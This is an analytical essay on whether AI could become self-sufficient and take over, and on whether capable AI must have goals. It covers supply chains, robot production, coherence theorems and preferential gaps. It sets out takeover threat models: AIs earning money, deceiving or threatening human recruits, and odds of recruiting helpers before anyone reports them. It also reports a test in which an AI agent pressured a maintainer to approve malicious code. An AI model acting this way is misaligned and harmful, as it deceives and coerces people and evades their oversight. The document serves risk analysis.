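An AI without capable robots would need people to keep its computers running. In August 2014, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave five reasons why machines would not come to rule the world, in an article for the news site Vox that was partly a response to Bostrom. One reason was that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repairs.

### Lee's regress

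Lee accepted that engineers might one day develop robots that look after machines and each other, but he thought it unlikely. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) quotes his explanation, which has four steps:

1. Machines need people to supply them with energy and materials and to repair them.
2. Robots that replaced those people would have to build, fix and supply every machine in the world, so they would be "fantastically complex".
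3. Such complex robots would need still more robots to service them, those robots would need servicing too, and so on.
4. Evolution solved this problem of "infinite regress" with the cell, a fairly simple building block that copies itself. Robots have nothing similar and probably won't soon.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. People are complex and need a lot of care, but that doesn't take an endless series of doctors, because doctors can treat each other. Two repair robots could likewise repair each other and the mining machines. The robots need closure, which means that together they can do every job involved in making and maintaining the whole group.

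It also matters how much work the servicing takes. Suppose that for every hour a robot works, other robots spend *r* hours repairing it and building its eventual replacement. Those hours need servicing as well, so the total for *N* hours of useful work is an endless sum:

total hours = *N* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = *N* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.1, 1,000 hours of useful work take about 1,111 hours in all. They take 2,000 hours if *r* is 0.5, and 10,000 if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and the robots can't keep up with their own repairs. Lee's regress would therefore stop a robot workforce from maintaining itself only if the robots broke down often enough. Nobody knows what *r* would be for a whole robot workforce, because people still do most of the repairs.

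Closure also has to cover every kind of job. A robot economy that could make everything except one type of valve would run down once it had used up its stock of valves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of designs for machines that copy themselves, describes a family of machines built from many small modules. Most of these machines could assemble ready-made modules into copies of themselves but couldn't make the modules.

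That supports Lee's point about the cell, which achieves closure in a tiny space. But an economy doesn't have to be tiny. The present world economy already makes and repairs everything in it, so closure is clearly possible on a large scale when people are part of the system. It is still unknown whether machines could take over all the jobs that people do.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone that would answer this question. Cotra defines this as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supplies and robots that support them, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died.

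Surviving without human labour would be much harder for AIs than keeping the power on. They would have to maintain and eventually replace their equipment, build more of it, and find new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran out. Intelligence alone wouldn't be enough. If people still ran the power plants by hand, an AI clever enough to run them might not be able to build the necessary robots before the power failed.

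In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that an industry would cross on the way from needing people to being better off without them:

- *Adequacy*: the machines can produce something without any people, however slowly.
- *Parity*: removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people.
- *Supremacy*: removing the people would increase output.

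She gives farming as an example of an industry that hasn't reached even adequacy. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but both would produce nothing if nobody could do any farm work. She says the same is true of every major sector of the economy. An industry can therefore automate nearly all of its work and still depend completely on the people who do the rest.

Lee's first premise has held up well by this standard. Twelve years of progress in AI have not produced a major industry that can run by itself. Cotra thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, and wouldn't be shocked if it were already there. But she expects the production of AI, from mines to chip plants to power stations, to take longer.

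### What a data centre needs

If everybody vanished and left a data centre running, the electricity would probably fail first. Gas-fired power stations need a constant supply of fuel, and somebody has to repair power lines after storms. A nuclear reactor can hold more than a year's fuel, but it shuts itself down when certain things go wrong and needs an operator to restart it. Solar panels and batteries might keep a small part of the data centre going for years.

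Inside the building, pumps and fans would wear out and servers would fail. Robots could replace them from a store of spare parts for a while. After that, the AIs would need new chips, which have the longest supply chain. Cotra's outline of that chain starts with mining very pure quartz. Factories then make silicon wafers, and lithography machines use light to print circuits on them. Every step needs equipment, chemicals and spare parts from other factories with supply chains of their own. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips.

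The chip industry also depends on tacit knowledge. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee consider what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

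Cotra answers that companies could train AI on the specialists' work, since automating it would be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Kelly's point about experiments counts against the second answer. Each failed batch of chips would use up time and materials, and the AIs would have to keep their existing computers running until they succeeded.

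Cotra says that AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and that it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. She thinks the shortfall will put great pressure on the industry to automate. Lee doubts that automation would help much, because he suspects that chip plants have already automated most routine work and that the scarce resource is expertise. If he is right, robots that could do only the physical work would not solve the shortage.

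Electricity could limit growth as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the most advanced AI models would need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028 and 100 by 2030. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, replying in the magazine Nautilus, points out that a typical power plant supplies about 1 gigawatt. Meeting that demand would take about 10 new plants by 2028 and 100 by 2030. Aschenbrenner thought natural gas from about 1,200 new wells could supply even the 100 gigawatts.

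Shortages like these are evidence about how fast the number of AIs can grow. They are weaker evidence about whether AIs could survive alone, because a population that stopped growing would need far fewer chips and power plants. But it would still need a working version of the whole supply chain, since making even one replacement chip requires a chip plant.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will be self-sufficient, although both expect rapid progress in software.

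| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20% chance of never |
| What holds robots back | Mainly their software | Hands, durability, energy use and the cost of repairs |
| How automation will spread | General-purpose robots will learn many jobs at once | Specialised machines will do 95 to 99% of a job, and people will do the rest |
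| What would lengthen Cotra's forecast or shorten Lee's | No progress in general-purpose robotics, or no further automation of chip and power production | Fast growth in cheap, reliable humanoid robots, even with poor hands |

Lee's main evidence comes from his own reporting on robots. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still far from common. He isn't sure why, though he suspects the reasons include repairs, human labour and thin profits. He expects that going from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable machines will take 10 to 20 years.

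Cotra suspects that existing robot bodies could do much more with better control. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives some support for this. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. A competent controller can therefore do skilled work with a machine that doesn't closely resemble a human body. But human crews maintained those machines, so these examples don't resolve Lee's point about repairs.

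Cotra and Lee could narrow their disagreement by agreeing on how many robots an AI population would need. Cotra asks Lee to imagine that production of good humanoids doubles every year. If it started at 10,000 a year, roughly the number of humanoids of any quality that she thinks companies make now, the total would reach 10 million after 10 years, 100 million after a little over 13, and a billion after nearly 17. Reaching each total would take about a year longer if each robot lasted only a year, and nearly seven years longer if each lasted only a week.

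On those assumptions, Cotra's ten-year forecast requires the AIs to manage with about 10 million humanoids, unless production grows faster. Lee's median of 50 years requires the doubling to start late or stall. He agrees that costs fall fairly predictably once mass production begins, but is unsure when anyone will have a robot worth mass-producing. Today's commercial humanoids don't settle that because they aren't yet very useful.

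### Converting the car factories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks that superintelligent AI wouldn't have to wait for the robot industry to grow from its present size. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, he described how a company with such an AI might expand into the physical world:

1. It buys car factories, or forms partnerships with their owners, and converts them to make robots. He thinks cars and robots use similar parts and materials.
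2. It pays millions of people to build and work in new factories. Those without the right skills hold up their phones, and the AI tells them which part goes where.
3. The factories produce robots for mining, transport, construction and manufacturing, along with machine tools.
4. Those machines build more factories, which make more machines, and people do less and less of the work.

Converting car factories to make robots could skip many years of doubling. Carmakers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If they could make one robot in place of each vehicle, they would make 100 million robots in little more than a year once the new production lines were running. It is far from certain that they could, because many of the robots would need good, durable hands, which cars don't need.

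Kokotajlo compares this to converting industry in wartime. War production shows that governments can redirect factories on a huge scale, but that this takes time. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in 1941 and didn't reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944. A superintelligence might plan such a project much better than Ford did, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

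Kokotajlo points out that grass can double in a few weeks and algae in a few hours, but he offers the comparison only as an upper bound on how fast a robot economy might eventually grow. Lee brought up the cell to show what robots lack, whereas Kokotajlo treats living things as evidence of what is physically possible. Both are right, but neither point establishes how long it would take to design a machine that grows like grass.

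Hossenfelder's article, published before that interview, responds to Aschenbrenner, who had imagined robot factories that copy themselves and quickly cover the Nevada desert. She asks where the materials would come from. If more robots mine and transport them, somebody has to build those robots first. Kokotajlo's scenario addresses this by having people do the early work and robots gradually replace them.

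Her other objection is stronger. A company can't greatly increase production of a complicated product unless the suppliers of every component expand too. If a robot has 100 essential components, and the supply of 99 doubles each year while the supply of the last grows by 10 per cent, robot production can grow by only 10 per cent a year once stocks of the last component run out. Engineers can sometimes redesign the robot to use less of the scarce part, but that also takes time. She adds that plans need approval, and that the physics laboratory CERN spent years and $20 million just planning its next collider. She concludes that the robot revolution will take "decades at best".

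CERN is a poor guide to how governments would treat robots, since no country fears that a rival will build a larger collider first. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the incentives for rapid automation would be huge, partly because it would help states develop new military technology. Governments might therefore waive their usual procedures. Opening a mine or expanding a chip plant would still take time, and neither Kokotajlo nor Hossenfelder estimates in detail how much.

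An AI might also try to avoid conventional factories. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call trees "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood". They argue that an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could design living factories for its own purposes. They guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA".

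Lee thinks the book contains the reply to this. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in his newsletter Understanding AI, he notes that Yudkowsky and Soares consider some evolved systems too complicated for anybody, however clever, to predict in detail. If so, he argues, a superintelligence couldn't design new forms of life without long and uncertain experiments. His objection counts against the one-week timescale, but it doesn't rule out living factories altogether, because breeders and engineers often get useful results from organisms they can't fully predict. In the Asterisk debate, he accepted that enough smart AI would probably find a route like this, though perhaps only after decades.

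### Taking over with human help

Some critics argue that AI couldn't take over while machines still depend on people. This has little support in history. Kings depended on farmers for food and still ruled them, because the farmers could rarely all refuse at once. Cotra thinks AI systems might likewise take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described how AIs without bodies might get that far in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He set aside whether they would want to, and assumed only human-level ability. He estimated that the computers used to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could earn money by trading or inventing things, and use it to rent servers and property. They could recruit people by deceiving them,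 threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them well later. A human would legally own their "AI headquarters", so the authorities might not notice it or know what to do about it.

Lee said in a discussion of one of his 2023 articles on Understanding AI that he couldn't accept the next step, in which the AIs build enough weapons to overpower civilization. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The workers will realise what they are making, and some will tell the government. A remote island would need a port and an airport first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce rifles, but a global war requires larger equipment.

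A simple calculation shows how much this argument depends on the number of people who have to know about the plan. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, and each might agree to help, report it or do nothing. If one report is enough to stop the plan, the chance of recruiting *n* helpers before anyone reports it is:

P(success) = (*a* / (*a* + *b*))^*n*

Here *a* is the chance that a person agrees and *b* is the chance that they report it.

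| Agreeing, compared with reporting | 1 helper | 10 helpers | 100 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 10 times as likely | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 100 times as likely | 99% | 91% | 37% |

A plan that requires a whole workforce to keep a secret is therefore nearly hopeless, while one that needs a few well-placed helpers might not be. The odds are unknown and would vary with the request. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an AI agent in one of its tests had pressured the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused. One refusal is weak evidence of how the next person would respond, but the case shows that an AI agent has already tried to get its way by pressuring a person, without anyone having authorised it to.

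People who help an AI without understanding what they are doing don't add to its risk of exposure, because they have nothing to report. One of Lee's readers gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers already follow software instructions about what to pack and send. Lee replied that he couldn't see how an AI would get from there to taking over the world. His argument remains strong for anything as conspicuous as a tank factory.

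He has also argued that an AI would be bad at recruiting. According to another discussion on Understanding AI, people trust those they know and can meet, while an AI starts without friends or a physical presence. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded professional canvassers in text weaken this argument for small requests from strangers, but not for dangerous requests.

In his 2025 review, Lee returned to the idea that resources matter more than intelligence. He argued that the physicists and codebreakers who helped the Allies win the Second World War were cleverer than Roosevelt and Churchill, but didn't end up in charge, because only governments had the means to use their discoveries. A rogue AI would begin with even fewer resources. Lee also agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that people would have other AIs to help them, and compared this to matching a chess program by running a second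 copy of it.

The scientists are a weak comparison, since they mostly wanted what their governments wanted and did not try to seize power. Lee's point about other AIs is more important. It assumes that those AIs would take our side, whereas Karnofsky's scenario assumes that AIs all over the world would coordinate against us. If they did, having more of them would make things worse.

Lee's objection is hardest to defend if people openly give AI control of physical systems. Karnofsky expected companies and governments to put AI in charge of robots, vehicles and weapons because it would be useful. In Kokotajlo's scenario, officials would know about the converted factories and approve of them. Lee accepts that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us. He recommends not giving it control of weapons and other key infrastructure.

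### What dependence protects

AI's dependence on humans is a better reason to think it wouldn't kill everyone. Cotra points out that until AIs are self-sufficient, killing everyone would destroy them too.

An AI's dependence on human labour does not fully protect people from it. The AI might misjudge how well it could cope alone, or pursue a goal that it could achieve before its power ran out. It might also help people to start a war or build a biological weapon without intending to kill everybody. An AI that needs some people also does not need everyone else. Cotra guessed that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed. That is only around 1 per cent of the world's population, though those workers also depend on others for food, medicine and other needs.

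The number of people an AI population would need should fall as automation spreads. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra suggested that it might eventually need only thousands, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thought the figure would be much higher because the jobs are scattered across the world. If an essential mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. But he agreed that AI might be able to direct a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people put up with it.

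Cotra pays attention to this number because it also affects how easily AIs could take over. If they needed a million willing workers, a strike could stop them. If they needed only a few hundred, they might find enough people to bribe or threaten. Humans could therefore lose their leverage well before AI becomes self-sufficient.

The remaining claim, that dependence at least delays the danger, is correct, because an AI that needed its own robots, power plants and chip factories would have to wait for somebody to build them. The wait could be less than ten years on Cotra's forecast and fifty or more on Lee's. But companies have good reason to shorten it, because each job that a machine takes over saves wages or relieves a labour shortage.

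People could deliberately try to keep AI dependent on human labour. One of Lee's readers proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, which inspectors could recognise more easily than they could detect a robot's hidden internet connection. Another objected that keeping AI out of the physical world would lose much of its economic benefit. Every country would also have to follow the ban, since one that ignored it could gain an economic and military advantage.

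Whatever governments decide, they would need to know how much AI still depends on human labour and industry. Cotra has proposed mapping the whole chain of production, counting the people needed at each stage, and tracking how that number changes.

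## What coherence arguments show about goals

Even an AI that could run its own mines and chip plants would have no reason to take control of anything unless it had a goal. Two early critics doubted that very capable AI would have goals at all.

### Tools and calculators

Holden Karnofsky, who later described how AIs might defeat humanity, began as a critic of the classical argument. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. One part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he does. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, but has no reason to trick him into taking it.

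Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs that both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out.

Karnofsky believed that a tool could have general intelligence, and that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default because practically all existing software could run as one. He also noticed that Omohundro had assumed the point in dispute by defining an AI as a system with goals.

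Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose which information to gather and which ideas to pursue. Karnofsky found this vague. A route planner also chooses which routes to examine, without trying to change anything on the road. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky classed the proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle".

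Karnofsky's tool is safest when people can understand its advice. One reader of the reposted objection imagined asking such a tool for peace on earth. It displays the message "press Enter for achieving peace", and two years later only crickets are left. If a plan is too complicated for anyone to check, having a person carry it out adds little protection.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made a similar objection in a December 2014 article for the online magazine Backchannel. According to extracts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he thought the popular dystopian vision of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared the fear that AI would pursue its own purposes to a fear that "a calculator will start making its own calculations".

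Etzioni combined his point about autonomy with doubts about capability. He wrote that software at the time couldn't pass science tests for fourth-graders, who are about nine. In 2019 a program from his own institute answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam. But that point about autonomy doesn't depend on how well machines do in exams.

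In the lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions", meaning that a system can have much of one and little of the other. His example of plenty of autonomy with not much intelligence was teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. AlphaGo was the reverse, because it could beat a Go champion but couldn't decide to play another game. He added that computer viruses aren't intelligent but are dangerous because they spread by themselves.

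The example of computer viruses makes Etzioni's argument less reassuring, because if a short program with no intelligence can be autonomous, autonomy is probably easy to add to an intelligent one. In a forum discussion of his 2014 article, one reader pointed out that a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by putting it in a loop, so that it keeps choosing and acting until some condition is met.

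Etzioni's lecture also shows how an obedient machine could do harm. He imagined asking a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive and having it delete a data set that had taken years to assemble. Though it has no purposes of its own, the assistant does harm by following an order too literally, much like Bostrom's machine that makes people smile by paralysing their faces. Etzioni's calculator is a good answer to people who expect machines to rebel, but Bostrom and Omohundro worried about machines that pursue the goals people give them.

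### The money pump

Yudkowsky and Omohundro also had an argument that capable systems would come to behave like agents with consistent goals. It has four steps:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will avoid such losses.
3. It will therefore act as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent values it.
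4. An agent that maximises a utility function will usually seek resources and resist being switched off, by instrumental convergence.

The standard illustration of the first step is a *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A.

| Swap | The agent gives up | It receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
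| 1 | A and $1 | C | $1 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $2 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $3 |

After three swaps the agent has what it started with and three dollars less. If it never learns, a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent's money runs out.

The agent loses money to a trader only if somebody offers it these swaps and it fails to see where they lead. It could keep its circular preferences and refuse to trade with that person. But circular preferences can also waste resources when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. For example, an assistant that keeps rearranging a warehouse because each layout looks better than the last will waste fuel.

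The example also assumes that getting A back leaves the agent where it began. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped money out of the traveller, but the traveller wanted to visit Paris. An observer who sees only the trades can't tell whether an agent is confused or wanted the round trip.

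### From consistent choices to expected utility

Even a perfect money pump would show only that preferences shouldn't run in circles. The third step of the argument needs much more than that. It usually relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results. An agent maximises *expected utility* if it always chooses the lottery with the highest average utility, weighted by probability:

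expected utility = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

Here each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *u* is its utility. A half chance of an outcome worth 10 and a half chance of one worth 0 have an expected utility of 5, so the agent would choose that lottery over a certain outcome worth 4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit this pattern if, and only if, its preferences satisfy four conditions:

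- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries, preferring one of them or being indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of Z doesn't reverse that preference.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

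People regularly violate independence. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many take the chance of $5 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller.

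People whose choices don't maximise expected utility still build companies and win wars, so an AI could be dangerous without maximising it either. An AI may also be able to maximise expected utility and be safe.

### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2018 that the fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. The proof takes one line. For every history of the world so far, *h*, and every possible action, *a*, let:

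*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

A robot that lies on the floor and twitches once a second can be described as a perfect maximiser. A utility function could give it one point for each twitch it actually makes and nothing for doing anything else, so after a minute it would have 60 points, the maximum possible. If somebody unplugged it after 30 seconds, its behaviour would maximise a slightly different function that gives points for lying still from then on. The robot doesn't need money or computers, and it has no reason to resist being unplugged.

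AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the logical point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and so can't require goal-directedness. Whether a machine will twitch or conquer the world can't be predicted just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

The usual reply is that nobody was worried about robots that value their own twitches. If a system cares only about results, such as how much money is in an account next year, then electricity and computers probably would help it. But that reply adds a premise about what the system cares about, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply. If an AI could predict the effects of its actions with certainty, the conditions about lotteries would hardly matter, and the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of possible histories, with any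 history at the top.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity is one candidate for that connection. A few lines of text stating the aim of chess help to predict thousands of moves by a good program. The twitching robot's utility function is as long as the list of its twitches, so it predicts nothing that the list doesn't already contain. It seems reasonable to call a system goal-directed only when a short statement of its goal predicts much of what it does. By that standard, though, observers can't deduce whether a system has goals from its intelligence and have to study its behaviour to find out.

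Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI. He complained that many people in the field believed they had a mathematical proof of the danger, when their case rested on judgments about how people would build AI.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, attacked the third step of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He checked the theorems that AI safety writers had cited and found none showing that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid pointless losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. "Dutch book" results show that some agents will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, rules out inferior strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

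Thornley concentrated on completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to either option would make them prefer it. But many people with no preference between the egg and the album would still have none if a dollar were added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. An agent with such gaps can't be a maximiser of expected utility, because a maximiser with no preference between two options must assign them equal utility, and a small bonus to either would then break the tie.

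There is a money pump for gaps too:

1. The agent can have the egg plus a dollar. It turns this down, which its preferences allow, to go on to a second choice.
2. It can now have the album or the egg without the dollar. It takes the egg, which its preferences also allow.

The agent has ended up with an egg when it could have had an egg and a dollar. But unlike the agent with circular preferences, it never had to make the losing choice. To prevent this loss, Thornley proposes a rule that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has refused the egg and the dollar takes the album instead of the egg alone. Thornley shows that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, the rule protects it from every money pump of this kind without ever requiring it to act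 against its preferences.

This is a strong answer to anyone who claims a theorem, but a weaker guide to how AI will behave, partly because following the rule makes an agent with incomplete preferences act somewhat more like one with complete preferences. Once the agent has turned down the egg and the dollar, it acts as though it preferred the album to the egg alone, and a long series of such choices might make the resemblance much closer. To follow the rule, the agent would also have to remember every relevant option it had refused.

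Preferential gaps don't make an agent harmless, either. An agent that can't rank eggs against albums might still want as many of both as possible, and take whatever resources would help it get them. Gaps would help most if designers could choose which outcomes they fall between. In later work, Thornley has proposed training AI to have no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so that it wouldn't give up anything to influence the timing. That proposal couldn't work if capable agents had to have complete preferences, so his conclusion has practical value even though it doesn't predict what developers will build.

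### Services without an agent

"Reframing Superintelligence", a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a limited task, rather than as one powerful agent. To develop a vaccine, for instance, people might use one service to read the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan trials, choosing between the options at each stage. Some services would help to develop better ones, so AI research could speed itself up without any single system trying to improve itself.

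Drexler's proposal extends Karnofsky's tool from one program to a whole economy. It also answers the suspicion that great ability requires a single mind with a single purpose, since a company can do things that none of its departments could do alone, and no department needs to share the company's goals. But companies do behave as if they had goals. If people set each service's output to start the next service automatically and stopped reviewing the results, the whole collection might pursue an outcome that nobody had chosen. Drexler's proposal shows that people could use superhuman abilities without building a superhuman agent. Whether they will keep the services separate depends on engineering and business.

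### Pressure towards consistency

Grace thinks Shah's argument is logically sound but that people draw too much from it. Coherence could matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it could make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also points out that a system can look consistent from outside while its actual preferences conflict. She compares two parked cars, one with a couple enjoying a chat and the other with a couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple agree.

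In her AI example, an assistant buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week, more than at the start, for evening-only access and morning classes they can't attend. Shah could write down a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant really values its owner's money and access to the gym, it has a reason to change how it weighs them. Its makers would have the same reason to fix it, and customers would prefer a rival that didn't waste their money.

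Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed, because inconsistent effort partly cancels itself out. If an agent spends 60 hours working towards something and 40 hours undoing it, it makes 20 hours' worth of progress. If it spent all 100 hours working towards it, it would make five times as much. She thinks a correction is very unlikely to turn an ordinary assistant into a robot that values particular twitches, since the assistant starts out caring about things such as money and clicks.

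She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can't be overwhelming, though engineers can redesign software much faster than evolution changes people. She also accepts that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. Fixing a route planner that contradicts itself improves its routes but doesn't give it goals of its own. Her argument therefore explains how a system with rough, conflicting aims might become better at pursuing them, but it applies only if the system already has such aims.

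### What buyers and training reward

The aims could come from customers and developers. Readers of Karnofsky's objection pointed out that people already let software act by itself when it is faster or better than they are, as with autopilots and trading programs. A trading program that waited for a person to approve each order would usually be too late. Waiting also slows less urgent work. Anthropic's agents spend most of their session time waiting for people, so they would finish much sooner without the waits.

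Karnofsky anticipated that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that conventional wisdom considers it extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before one is very sure it will be helpful. He thought anyone who did so would be choosing "shortsighted greed" and should be stopped by security measures. That reply is much less convincing now that AI companies openly sell agents that write code, use websites and run for hours, and customers want these agents because they need less supervision.

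Training can push in the same direction. Suppose a developer gives a model tasks of 50 steps and rewards it only when it finishes one. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will finish 36 per cent of the tasks. If it learns to notice and repair half of its mistakes, it will finish 61 per cent, and if it repairs nine out of ten, it will finish 90 per cent. Rewarding only finished tasks therefore selects against robots that merely twitch and favours models that keep working towards a result when something goes wrong, which is much of what people mean by goal-directedness.

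This argument is better than the one from coherence because it explains why a system would pursue results, but it is much less general. It doesn't apply to a model that developers train only to predict text or plan routes, and it supports expecting only as much goal-directedness as the training tasks require. A model could work persistently on a program for a week and then stop, with no goals about what happens afterwards. It might still do harm during that week, for example by taking computers it had no permission to use. But the classical argument that AI would take over depends on the AI having goals that make lasting control worthwhile, and training on week-long tasks doesn't obviously produce such goals.

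Karnofsky's claim that a very capable AI could be a mere tool still stands, because no theorem shows that an intelligent system must have goals. His expectation that AI would normally be a tool has held up much less well, since it depended on what people would choose to build. Theory can't settle whether systems trained to finish tasks will have goals beyond those tasks, which only experiments on such systems could show.

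## How goal-directed today's AI agents are

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on language models since 2025, and about 1,200 AI agents provided an unplanned case in July 2026. The results are easier to interpret if we separate two things people mean when they say an AI has a goal. An agent shows *persistence within a task* if it keeps working towards the assigned result despite obstacles. It has a *stable goal across tasks* if it pursues the same outcome whatever task it is given. An agent can show persistence within a task without having a stable goal across tasks.

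### From predicting text to doing jobs

During pretraining, developers feed a language model an enormous amount of writing and adjust it until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. It can then continue a love letter or a ransom note equally well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes models at this stage as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", meaning that each word leads to the next without anything steering the whole text towards a result.

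Developers then train the model to give answers that people rate as helpful. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Finally, they connect it to software that runs a loop:

1. The software gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and asks to use a tool, for example to run a program or open a web page.
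3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or its budget runs out.

Each part contributes something different to the agent's goals.

| Part | What it contributes | How long that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Knowledge of the goals people have, and the ability to write like someone who has them | Until developers retrain the model |
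| Later training | Habits, such as following instructions and not giving up | Until developers retrain the model |
| Instructions | The particular result to work towards | Usually one run |
| Saved notes and files | A way for later runs to continue the work | As long as the files exist |

Most of an agent's goals at any moment come from its instructions and last only until the run ends. If a model has longer-lasting goals, they are most likely in the habits it learned in training. One way to look for them is to ask the model what it prefers.

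### Preferences on paper

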